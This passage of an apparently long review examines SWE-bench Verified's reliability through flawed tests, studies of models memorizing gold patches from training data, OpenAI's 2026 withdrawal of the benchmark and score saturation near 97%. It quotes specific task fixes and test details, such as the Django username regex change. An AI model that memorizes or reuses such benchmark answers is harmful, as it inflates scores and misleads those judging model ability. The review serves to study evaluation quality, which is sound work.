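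METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a pull request after review. METR thinks that better instructions could remove many of the objections about quality. It also lists limits of the study. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The sample covers one scaffold and three of the 12 projects, and newer models may do better. Mergeable patches seemed to be increasing more slowly than test scores, but this trend mostly disappeared when METR considered only models that led the field at their release.

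The main comparison assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found one issue, or 3.7%, where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The patches were not a random sample, and with so few issues the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The maintainers applied their usual standards, so they would have turned down a working fix with poor style. The check is therefore weak evidence that false rejections had disappeared from Verified.

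### How both errors affect one score

Most of these studies could lower the scores but not raise them. As Wu and colleagues note, adding tests to a fixed set of patches can never increase the number that pass. Finding correct fixes among the failures requires re-examining the existing tests.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) flags 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified because their tests require something the issue does not specify. The flagged tasks include 26 of the 45 rated as taking over an hour. On average, the 30 leading submissions solved about 30% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When the researchers regraded failed patches on flagged tasks, 72% of the verdicts changed. In a control group, 32% also changed, which suggests that the regrading was sometimes too generous.

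Combining these results with those of SWE-ABS can show what happens to a typical leading system. The two sets of 30 submissions may not be identical, but both average about 74%. The average submission in the SWE-ABS study passed 368 tasks and failed 132. The new tests would reject 73 of the passes, and about 81 of the failures would be on tasks with flagged tests. Suppose, given the uncertainty in the regrading, that half of those 81 patches were correct.

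| | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 368 |
| Wrong fixes accepted | −73 |
| Correct fixes rejected | +41 |
| Correctly solved | 336 |

The correction changed 114 verdicts, nearly a quarter of the benchmark, but lowered the score by only about six points, to 67%. In terms of the score formula given earlier, the tests would be rejecting 12% of correct fixes and accepting 45% of wrong ones.

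The net effect of weak and over-strict tests differs between systems. Without adjusting for false rejections, SWE-ABS lowered the score of TRAE's leading submission by 16.6 points and that of OpenHands with GPT-5 by 10.6, reducing the gap between them from seven points to one. A system that writes unusual but correct fixes could lose more points to over-strict tests than it gains from weak ones.

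## Had the models seen the answers? Tests for contamination (2025–2026)

Even a correct fix can give a false picture of a model's ability if the model remembered it from training instead of working it out. Riddell and colleagues had already linked exposure to answers in training to higher scores on MBPP, and SWE-bench is especially open to contamination because its issues, fixes and tests are all public. From 2025, several groups tried to find out what models remembered and how much of their scores this explained.

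### How the fixes reach the training data

A model can learn the answers without seeing SWE-bench. A merged fix becomes part of the project's code and often stays there for years. AI companies train on recent copies of popular projects so that their models know the current versions, and those copies contain the fixes.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of SWE-bench Verified appears in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023. The collection contains all 12 of the benchmark's projects and 78.9% of its gold patches. Most of the benchmark's fixes date from before 2023, and the training data of nearly every leading model in the study extends into 2024 or later.

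A model can pick up different things from this material:

| What the model knows | Example |
|---|---|
| The fix | Django task 11099 replaces `$` with `\Z` in two lines |
| The project | Django keeps its login code in `django/contrib/auth` |
| Later releases | Django 4.1 added an option called `edit_only` |

A programmer who has used Django for years also knows where its login code is. Familiarity with a project is therefore a real skill, although it won't help with a company's private code. Knowledge of later releases is harder to defend as a skill, since nobody fixing the issue at the time could have had it. If a model recalls the fix itself, the task no longer tests problem-solving.

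However, a model that has seen a fix in training may still fail to reproduce it. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all of the top ten submissions to Verified failed, even though the fix was already in the project's code when the models' training data ended. In 16 of these tasks, the models changed the wrong part of the code.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic which file needed changing to resolve an issue. The models were given the project's name and the issue text, but none of the code. An answer counted only if it matched the full path of a file in the gold patch. The projects in Verified have about 760 Python files on average. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time.

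For comparison, they used 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 newer issues from the same 12 projects, and 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. They also repeated the test after excluding issues that reveal the path, which make up 27% of Verified. The averages below come from their charts.

| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without issues that reveal the path |
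|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

(The paper gives 53% as the best result on outside projects, although its chart shows 56% for Claude Opus 4.)

Liang and colleagues concluded that models remember particular tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's 12 projects. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second, because the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from outside projects. The models' advantage therefore seems limited to the older issues.

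That advantage could have causes other than memory. For example, newer bugs may be harder to locate, or may lie in files that were moved or created after the model's training. There is also little sign that Verified's popularity made a difference. Excluding issues that reveal the file path, the models scored less than two points higher on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, and even that gap may exist because OpenAI's reviewers chose Verified's issues for their clarity.

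Liang and colleagues also set a harder task than naming the file to fix. They deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight models to write them again, using the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the result that also appeared in the project's fixed code. Claude Opus 4 matched 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects. The pattern was much weaker for GPT-4.1, at 8.3%, 6.1% and 6.0%.

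They also checked whether each model's code was closer to the fixed version or the faulty one. On newer issues, six of the eight models produced code slightly closer to the faulty version. One would expect this if the models were partly repeating whichever version they had seen in training.

In the last test, the models saw only the code leading up to a change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, because many fixes are tiny. For example, the fix for Astropy task 12907 replaces a `1` with `right`. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so there is no result on newer code to show how often models match a fix by chance.

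### Getting models to recite the fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a more direct test. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified.

GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it could vary its questions and instructions, or write the opening words of the tested model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. OpenAI reviewed the strong examples by hand before publishing some of them.

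The clearest published case of contamination is Django task 11099. Django's rule for valid usernames used `$` to mark the end of the name. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with one. The gold patch uses `\Z` instead, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI says that Gemini, given only the task's ID, described the bug and wrote out the patch, including the file, both changed lines and their line numbers.

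OpenAI's other two examples are weaker. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of Django task 11451, which is to stop Django from querying the database when a login has no username. It reproduced the condition that the gold patch adds, `if username is None or password is None`, and OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch. But the answer, which GPT-5.2 labelled approximate, puts the check too early. Some Django sites identify users by another field, such as an email address, which the function reads later. GPT-5.2's version would stop before reading it, so those users couldn't log in.

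Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy task 13236 word for word. But the gold patch deletes these lines, so any model attempting the task can read them in the code it receives, and remembering them gives it little advantage.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite. It says the same method found far fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark it recommends instead, so persistent questioning doesn't produce equally strong results on every public benchmark. The test measures what a questioner who has the answer can draw out of a model, but not whether the model uses that knowledge when it solves the task.

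*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model was recalling answers while it solved tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine Verified tasks, each in five separate sessions. On Django 11099 and 11451, it produced the same patch all five times, in about five seconds and without any analysis. The patches fitted code that the model had not seen in the session, and they passed the tests.

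On Astropy 13236, by contrast, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem and its patches varied. OpenAI had presented this task as one of three examples of strong contamination, but this later Claude model showed no sign of recall. Nearly identical patches also don't prove that a model remembered the fix. On Astropy 7606, the model wrote five such patches, but they looked little like the gold patch and none could be applied. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common recall is.

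Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how often models recall tasks in Verified. They gave each model a task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed the rest piece by piece. At each step, people compared the model's guesses with hidden information about the fix. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, but this includes naming the right file or function, which a model can sometimes infer from the issue. Models recalled the actual patch or tests on more than 18% of tasks. That is in the same range as the 11.7% to 31.6% that Liang's group found by having models continue the code, although the two groups tested different models.

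### Disguising the projects

Remembering a fix raises the score only if the model would otherwise have failed. To see how models do without familiar cues, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises a project while keeping its behaviour the same. It makes four changes:

1. It rewords the issue, and a second language model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. It renames the project's files, classes and functions consistently. For instance, `QuerySet` in Django might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converts the model's commands back to the real names before running them.
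3. It changes the order of functions and classes within files.
4. It rewrites the code near the bug in a different form, leaving the bug in place.

The last two changes apply only to the files or code that the gold patch touches. After making them, the group ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

| Model | Original score | Disguised score | Drop | Drop from renaming alone |
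|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points | Not tested |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop can't be compared with the others. The drops on the full benchmark range from 6.0 to 11.2 points.

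Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, largely by making the code harder to search. In Django task 11999, the issue concerns a method whose name follows the pattern `get_FOO_display`. In the original code, the agent searched for that pattern and soon found the right file. In the disguised version, the pattern had become `render_FOO_label` and the folders had unfamiliar names. The agent produced the same patch but took 217 actions instead of 37. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, more than 80% of the extra actions across the benchmark went to exploring the code, and the rest to editing and testing.

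A drop like this can have causes other than remembered fixes. Renaming also stops models from using ordinary knowledge of Django, and it may make the code harder to understand, since "ledger" is an odd name for a database query. The group saw a similar effect on a set of questions about how other projects' code works, which have no bug fixes to remember. GPT-5.4-mini's score on these questions fell from 70.4 to 65.7, mostly because of renaming, though DeepSeek's hardly changed.

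To test whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Its number of actions rose by only 8% with the disguise, compared with 76% on Verified.

This gives weak support to the idea that familiarity explains the drop on Verified. If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have lost four or five of its 19 tasks, and chance differences between runs could hide a loss of that size. The newer tasks also come from a different collection, so the model may have known those projects less well. Disguising new issues from Django or SymPy would help separate knowledge of a project from memory of its old fixes.

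### Rescoring without the exposed tasks

Wu and colleagues left the tasks unchanged and looked at which ones a model had probably been trained on. Their tool, BenchChecker, first tests whether the model was trained on the project by asking it to complete passages that appear repeatedly in the project but end in a word that is rare elsewhere. If the model gets enough of these right, BenchChecker looks at the project's code as it stood at the model's training cutoff. It marks the task as exposed if that code still contained the fix or an equivalent.

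On three open models with known training data, BenchChecker identified 98% of the exposed Verified tasks and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the others. Every commercial model the group tested appeared to have seen every project, so in practice the "clean" tasks are those whose fixes the project later removed or substantially rewrote.

For most of the top ten submissions to Verified, 174 of the 500 tasks were clean. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest drop, 8.3 percentage points, from 70.4% on all tasks to 62.1% on the clean ones. Wu and colleagues report this as a relative drop of 11.8%, measured against the original score. On the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in several languages, the relative drop reached 55.9% for SWE-agent with Llama 4. But that system solved only 20 of the 128 tasks, including 4 of the 58 clean ones. If two more of the 20 solved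 tasks had been clean, the drop would have been about 34%.

The clean tasks in Verified are also harder. Those that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take one to four hours make up 8% of Verified but 14% of the clean set, perhaps because projects are more likely to revise long fixes later. A fairer comparison takes each submission's success rate on the clean tasks in each time band and weights the bands as in the full benchmark:

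| Submission | All tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

Across all ten submissions, the average drop shrinks from 6.4 points to 3.3. Picking 174 tasks at random could easily move a score by that much, and averaging over the ten submissions doesn't reduce that variation much, because they all attempted nearly the same tasks. The clean tasks may also be harder than others in the same time band.

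Older models' scores fell more. The best GPT-4 submission dropped from 22.4% to 12.9%, and reweighting raises the second figure only to about 15%. Wu and colleagues take the smaller drops among newer models as a sign that these rely less on memory. The newer models can solve some tasks without having the fix in their training data, since all ten top submissions solved the same 61 clean tasks. In 21 of those, however, the issue itself hinted at the solution.

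BenchChecker could also understate contamination. It doesn't detect whether a model's training data included fixes from release notes or online discussions, and it can miss older copies of the code. Training on some of a benchmark's tasks can also improve a model's results on the rest. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3, an open model, on exact copies of half of MBPP. Its score rose by 17 points on that half and by 9 points on the other half. Comparing only the two halves would therefore have shown just 8 points of the 17-point gain.

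Companies can't easily filter such material out either. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for problems equivalent to benchmark problems but worded differently, and found at least one for every problem in MBPP. They tried the filters that AI companies have described, along with some standard methods, and none removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The study didn't cover SWE-bench, but models now train on large collections of similar bug-fixing tasks, so duplicates of its problems could get past the filters too.

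### Checking patches for signs of copying

AI companies have also begun to screen their own results. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview in the system card it published in April 2026. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the card, a Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorised it. Identical code and distinctive comments raise the estimate. The screening model ignores similarities that would appear in any competent programmer's fix.

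If the screen flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed it from every model's score. The company repeated the comparison with stricter and looser thresholds, and Mythos Preview kept its lead at every threshold (*Section 6* of the same summary). Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, ran a similar check on its own tasks and reported no clear evidence that models had memorised the solutions (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026, *SWE Atlas*).

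A screen of this kind can show whether copied patches explain one model's lead over another, but it is less useful for measuring how many points memorization adds to a score. A model may copy a fix it could have written anyway, in which case removing the task makes the score too low. A model can also reproduce the idea behind a memorized fix in different code, particularly after a long session of editing and testing, and a text comparison would probably miss that.

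### Why memory matters most when the issue leaves something out

If a model remembers the answers to a share m of tasks, and would solve a share p of those tasks without help, memory raises its score by

m(1 − p)

A strong model gains little from remembering the answer to a clear task, because it would probably have solved the task anyway. For example, a model might solve 90% of clear tasks unaided but only 5% of those whose tests demand something the issue doesn't mention. If it also remembered a quarter of the answers in each group, its score would rise by 2.5 points on the clear tasks and almost 24 points on the others.

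OpenAI saw this happen in Django task 14725. The tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which lets people edit existing records in a form but not add new ones. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for an option with that name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that `edit_only` was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and a decision to implement it. The model didn't recite the gold patch, but it used the option's name from Django's later release notes, the one detail it couldn't have found in the issue or the code.

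This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Together they account for 6.2 points on Verified. GPT-5.2 may not have solved all of them from memory, because a model can sometimes guess a name or an error message, and OpenAI describes the model's reasoning on only this one. But 6.2 points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

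The other methods don't isolate the points a model gains by remembering a particular answer either, and the results come from different models. The disguised projects suggest a loss of 6 to 11 points, but that includes the loss of ordinary familiarity with the code. The top submissions scored 4 to 8 points lower on tasks with no surviving fix, or 1 to 5 points lower after the adjustment for difficulty. The evidence that models remember some fixes is strong, but it doesn't support the view that memory accounts for most of a leading model's score.

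Memorization can also hide faults in the tests. A model that remembers the developers' choice of name or wording can pass an over-strict test, so r in the score formula is lower for that model. If two models are equally good at fixing bugs, the one whose makers filtered its training data more carefully may therefore score lower.

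## The stall near 80% and OpenAI's withdrawal (2025–2026)

Scores on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled in the year after its release, then nearly stopped rising at about 80%. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. It had found faults in dozens of the tasks that models kept failing, along with signs that models had memorized some of the answers. By September, ten models had passed 90%, although scores should have stopped at about 84% if the faulty tasks were truly unsolvable.

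### From 33% to 97%

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

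The models' developers reported all of these scores except the last, which comes from Vals AI, a company that tests models itself. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the Claude 3.5 Sonnet score among leaderboard submissions, and There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools, gives the Opus 4.5 score.

Some other systems had already scored higher than GPT-4o's 33.2%. An Amazon system submitted in July 2024 scored 38.8%, and one called Honeycomb scored 40.6% in August.

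The score rose by almost 42 points in the year from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It rose by only six points over the next six months, and all of that gain came by November.

The rows are not fully comparable. Each developer chose its own scaffold, and OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 tasks. Vals AI gives nearly every model the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% with that scaffold, so the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 under the same conditions was almost 21 points.

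### When a gap between two models means something

A score on 500 tasks is an estimate of how a model would do on similar tasks in general. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / 500)

which is about 1.8 points when p is 80%. The usual 95% margin is twice that, or about 3.5 points either way.

Comparing two models is a little easier, because both attempt the same tasks and an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The gap between them depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If those make up a share d of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(d / 500).

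Figures in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) allow an estimate of d. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 scored 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8% with one attempt per task, and 84.4% of tasks were solved by at least one of them. These figures imply that two of the models differed on between 8% and 17% of tasks, averaged over the three pairs. The standard error of a gap is then 1.3 to 1.8 points, so a lead has to reach about 2.5 to 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

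By that measure, the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was not meaningful, and neither were most differences between leading models that winter. Of the 88 results that Vals AI has published, 40 lie between 70% and 80%. Developers can average several runs, as Anthropic did with five for Mythos Preview, but this reduces only the random variation between runs, not the uncertainty from which 500 tasks are in the benchmark.

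Scores near the maximum differ by only a few tasks. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 485, 482 and 481 tasks in Vals AI's tests. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

### OpenAI's second look at 138 tasks

In early 2026 it was unclear whether the stall reflected the limits of the models or of the tasks. OpenAI investigated the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

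Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the audit in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast episode released on the day of the withdrawal. She believed the audit's reviewers could see the models' solutions, and said that faults are much easier to find by studying a strong attempt than by reading the task alone. The 2024 reviewers had no strong attempts to study, which may be why they missed so many faults.

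| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require an unstated detail | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check unrequested behaviour | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other material faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No material fault | 56 | 40.6% |

OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint 4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

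The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports the function before running any tests. If a model's solution has no function with that name, Python raises an import error and none of the tests in that file run, so the model fails even if its diagrams are correct.

SymPy 18199 is an example of the other fault. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses a solution when a is a multiple of p. For example, the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

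That is all the model is asked to do, but the pull request behind the task fixed three issues. Among other changes, it made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, and OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The headline figure of 59.4% is the share of the 138 audited tasks that were faulty, not of all 500 tasks in the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved reliably. Some of those may also have poor tests, but the flaws did not prevent o3 from solving the tasks.

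Latent Space's introduction to the episode calls more than 60% of the remaining problems unsolvable, which is stronger than OpenAI's own description, "extremely difficult or impossible". OpenAI also slightly overstates its findings in its opening summary, where it describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct fixes, but its breakdown shows narrow or wide tests in 75.

### A ceiling that did not hold

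If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, so this limit would explain the stall.

Two other results seemed consistent with this. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the five leading submissions of June 2025 had solved 415 tasks between them. The three newer models in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* solved 422 between them.

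Scores then rose higher than a model could reach without passing some of the 82 faulty tasks. Mythos Preview's 93.9% is about 469 of the 500 tasks per run, so even if it solved all of the other 418, it must have passed at least 51 faulty ones. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5 passed at least 67.

Other estimates of the number of faulty tasks lead to the same problem. Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the five had solved, the total would be 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%, which Epoch AI still quotes.

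*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* gives a higher figure, the 117 tasks that two language models both judged over-strict.

| Estimate | Faulty tasks | Highest score without them | Faulty tasks Opus 5 must have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low | 25 | 95.0% | at least 10 |
| Brand and Denain, high | 50 | 90.0% | at least 35 |
| OpenAI's audit | 82 | 83.6% | at least 67 |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | 117 | 76.6% | at least 102 |

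According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling between 87% and 95%. Opus 5 exceeded that estimate too, so the puzzle remains even if OpenAI's count isn't exactly right.

OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing the list of 82 tasks, so that others could see which ones the new models pass and how. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI released its findings but no labels for individual tasks.

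### Remembered details and good guesses

OpenAI's explanation is memorization, and its direct evidence is that GPT-5.2 used an option name from Django's later release notes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, a model with the same knowledge could already have solved 449 tasks, or about 90%. Watkins found it hard to say what the benchmark's real ceiling was, but thought models had quite possibly reached it already.

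Anthropic disagreed that memorization explained its models' gains. At the main setting, its screen for memorized fixes removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks. Without those tasks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model, but weaker evidence about the 82 faulty tasks. If the screen removed 15% of Verified, or 75 tasks, and all of them were faulty, only seven faulty tasks would remain among 425. The ceiling would rise to 98%, and a score near 94% would not be surprising. If the screen removed 8%, at least 42 faulty tasks would remain among 460. The ceiling would be about 91%, and Mythos Preview would have passed some faulty tasks without any detected copying.

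Anthropic also reports that restoring the suspect tasks lowered the scores of two older Claude models but left Mythos Preview's roughly unchanged. It concedes that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions from the developers' fix.

A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing well. OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating `get_annotation`. A thorough programmer might also pass by doing more than the issue requires. In Django task 13794, a template filter fails to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed. The test also checks that two lazy whole numbers can be added. A fix inside the filter fails this test, but a more general fix to Django's lazy objects can pass it.

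The two language models in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* wrongly flagged four of 94 tasks that humans and earlier results had marked as sound. The tests for each of the four do require one unstated choice, such as the order of a list or the shape of an array, but nearly all the top submissions made that choice anyway. Models seem to share many habits with the programmers who wrote the tests. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, complained on the podcast that the benchmark had begun to measure how well models guess function names.

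Opus 5 must have passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged tasks. If each task depended on a single guess, the model would have had to guess right at least 87% of the time. Some of the flags may be wrong, but this suggests that the strongest models either guess very reliably or know some of the answers.

Memory and informed guessing are hard to separate. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues disguised the projects, but the disguise interferes with both.

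### How severe the audit was

OpenAI's method may have counted some tasks as flawed when they were only difficult. A task entered the audit if o3 did not solve it consistently, so the 138 audited tasks include some that o3 solved on some of its 64 attempts. Each task also had at least six reviewers, so more people could object than in 2024, although the second team should have weeded out some weak complaints.

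Brand and Denain had found faults in 35% of the difficult tasks they examined, using a deliberately strict standard. They counted one task as invalid because the issue mentions only negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes, though a good programmer would probably handle both. OpenAI's 59.4% is high by comparison, although the two samples differ.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* supports OpenAI's more basic point that many tests are unfair. On tasks held out to check the method, the two language models flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and only 4% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two models, then loosened the flagged tests in Verified, and each of the 30 leading submissions passed 33 to 60 more tasks. Some of that gain may come from tests that had become too lenient.

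However, these submissions had already solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average before any tests were loosened. A test that rejects many correct fixes can still be passed. The main mistake in the 84% ceiling is probably that it treats every unfair task as impossible. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in total, so at most 15 of the 82 can have been impossible for it.

### Repaired tasks and changed set-ups

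Repairs to the benchmark explain little of the rise. Most of the known repairs fixed installation problems and did not loosen narrow tests. Evaluators also left out some tasks because of installation problems, but too few to change scores much.

Scaffold changes can matter more. On February 12, 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and environments and changed its limits on how much text a model can process, and it reports that scores improved significantly. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

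A better scaffold can't explain most of the rise to 97%, because Vals AI used the same one for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The gains there were largest on the longer tasks:

| Estimated time to fix | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 40% | 90% |

A model with a command line can read a project's version history, which may contain the developers' later fix. Epoch AI prevents this by deleting the later history and blocking internet access. Vals AI says it uses isolated sandboxes but mentions neither precaution, so leakage during a run remains possible, though there is no direct evidence that it raised these scores.

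Taken together, the evidence favours a mixture of real improvement, good guesses and remembered details. How much each contributed is unknown.

### Who kept reporting the score

OpenAI argued that gains on Verified now mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. On the podcast, Glaese described this as normal for a benchmark, saying that Verified had been valuable when models solved about 20% of it, but that gains of 0.1 points at 80% were meaningless.

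Anthropic kept publishing its scores, including 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. It argued that Mythos Preview's lead held up after the screen for remembered fixes, and that the model had made similar gains on private coding tests that no model could have trained on. Mythos Preview also scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 65.4% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did leave MMMU-Pro, which tests models with questions about images, out of the same document because it had found many of the images in its training data and could not tell how much they had helped.

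This undercuts the strongest form of OpenAI's claim. A 13-point rise that also shows up on several other benchmarks is some evidence of a model's ability, even if the exact score is unreliable, but a lead of one or two points is not.

Other developers also kept reporting scores, including Alibaba, which reported 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May. Vals AI kept testing new models until September, and it used the same scaffold for all of them, which made its results easier to compare than the developers' own. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Researchers also continued to use it, sometimes to study its faults.

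Ganhotra offers a commercial explanation. Verified scores had become a regular part of product launches and sales presentations, and a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs found that they routinely consulted outside benchmarks when choosing a model. Anthropic noted in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 announcement that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems as possibly memorised. Ganhotra complains that developers know enough to add such footnotes but publish the headline numbers anyway.

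## SWE-bench Pro: the recommended successor and its audit (September 2025–July 2026)

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released five months earlier. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on July 8, 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Pro and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to avoid the known faults of the older benchmarks. It chose longer tasks, took them from code that AI companies have a legal or practical reason not to train on, and paid people to write down the details the tests require.

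### Longer tasks from copyleft and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from 18 startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

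Most published scores are for the 731 public tasks, and so is OpenAI's audit.

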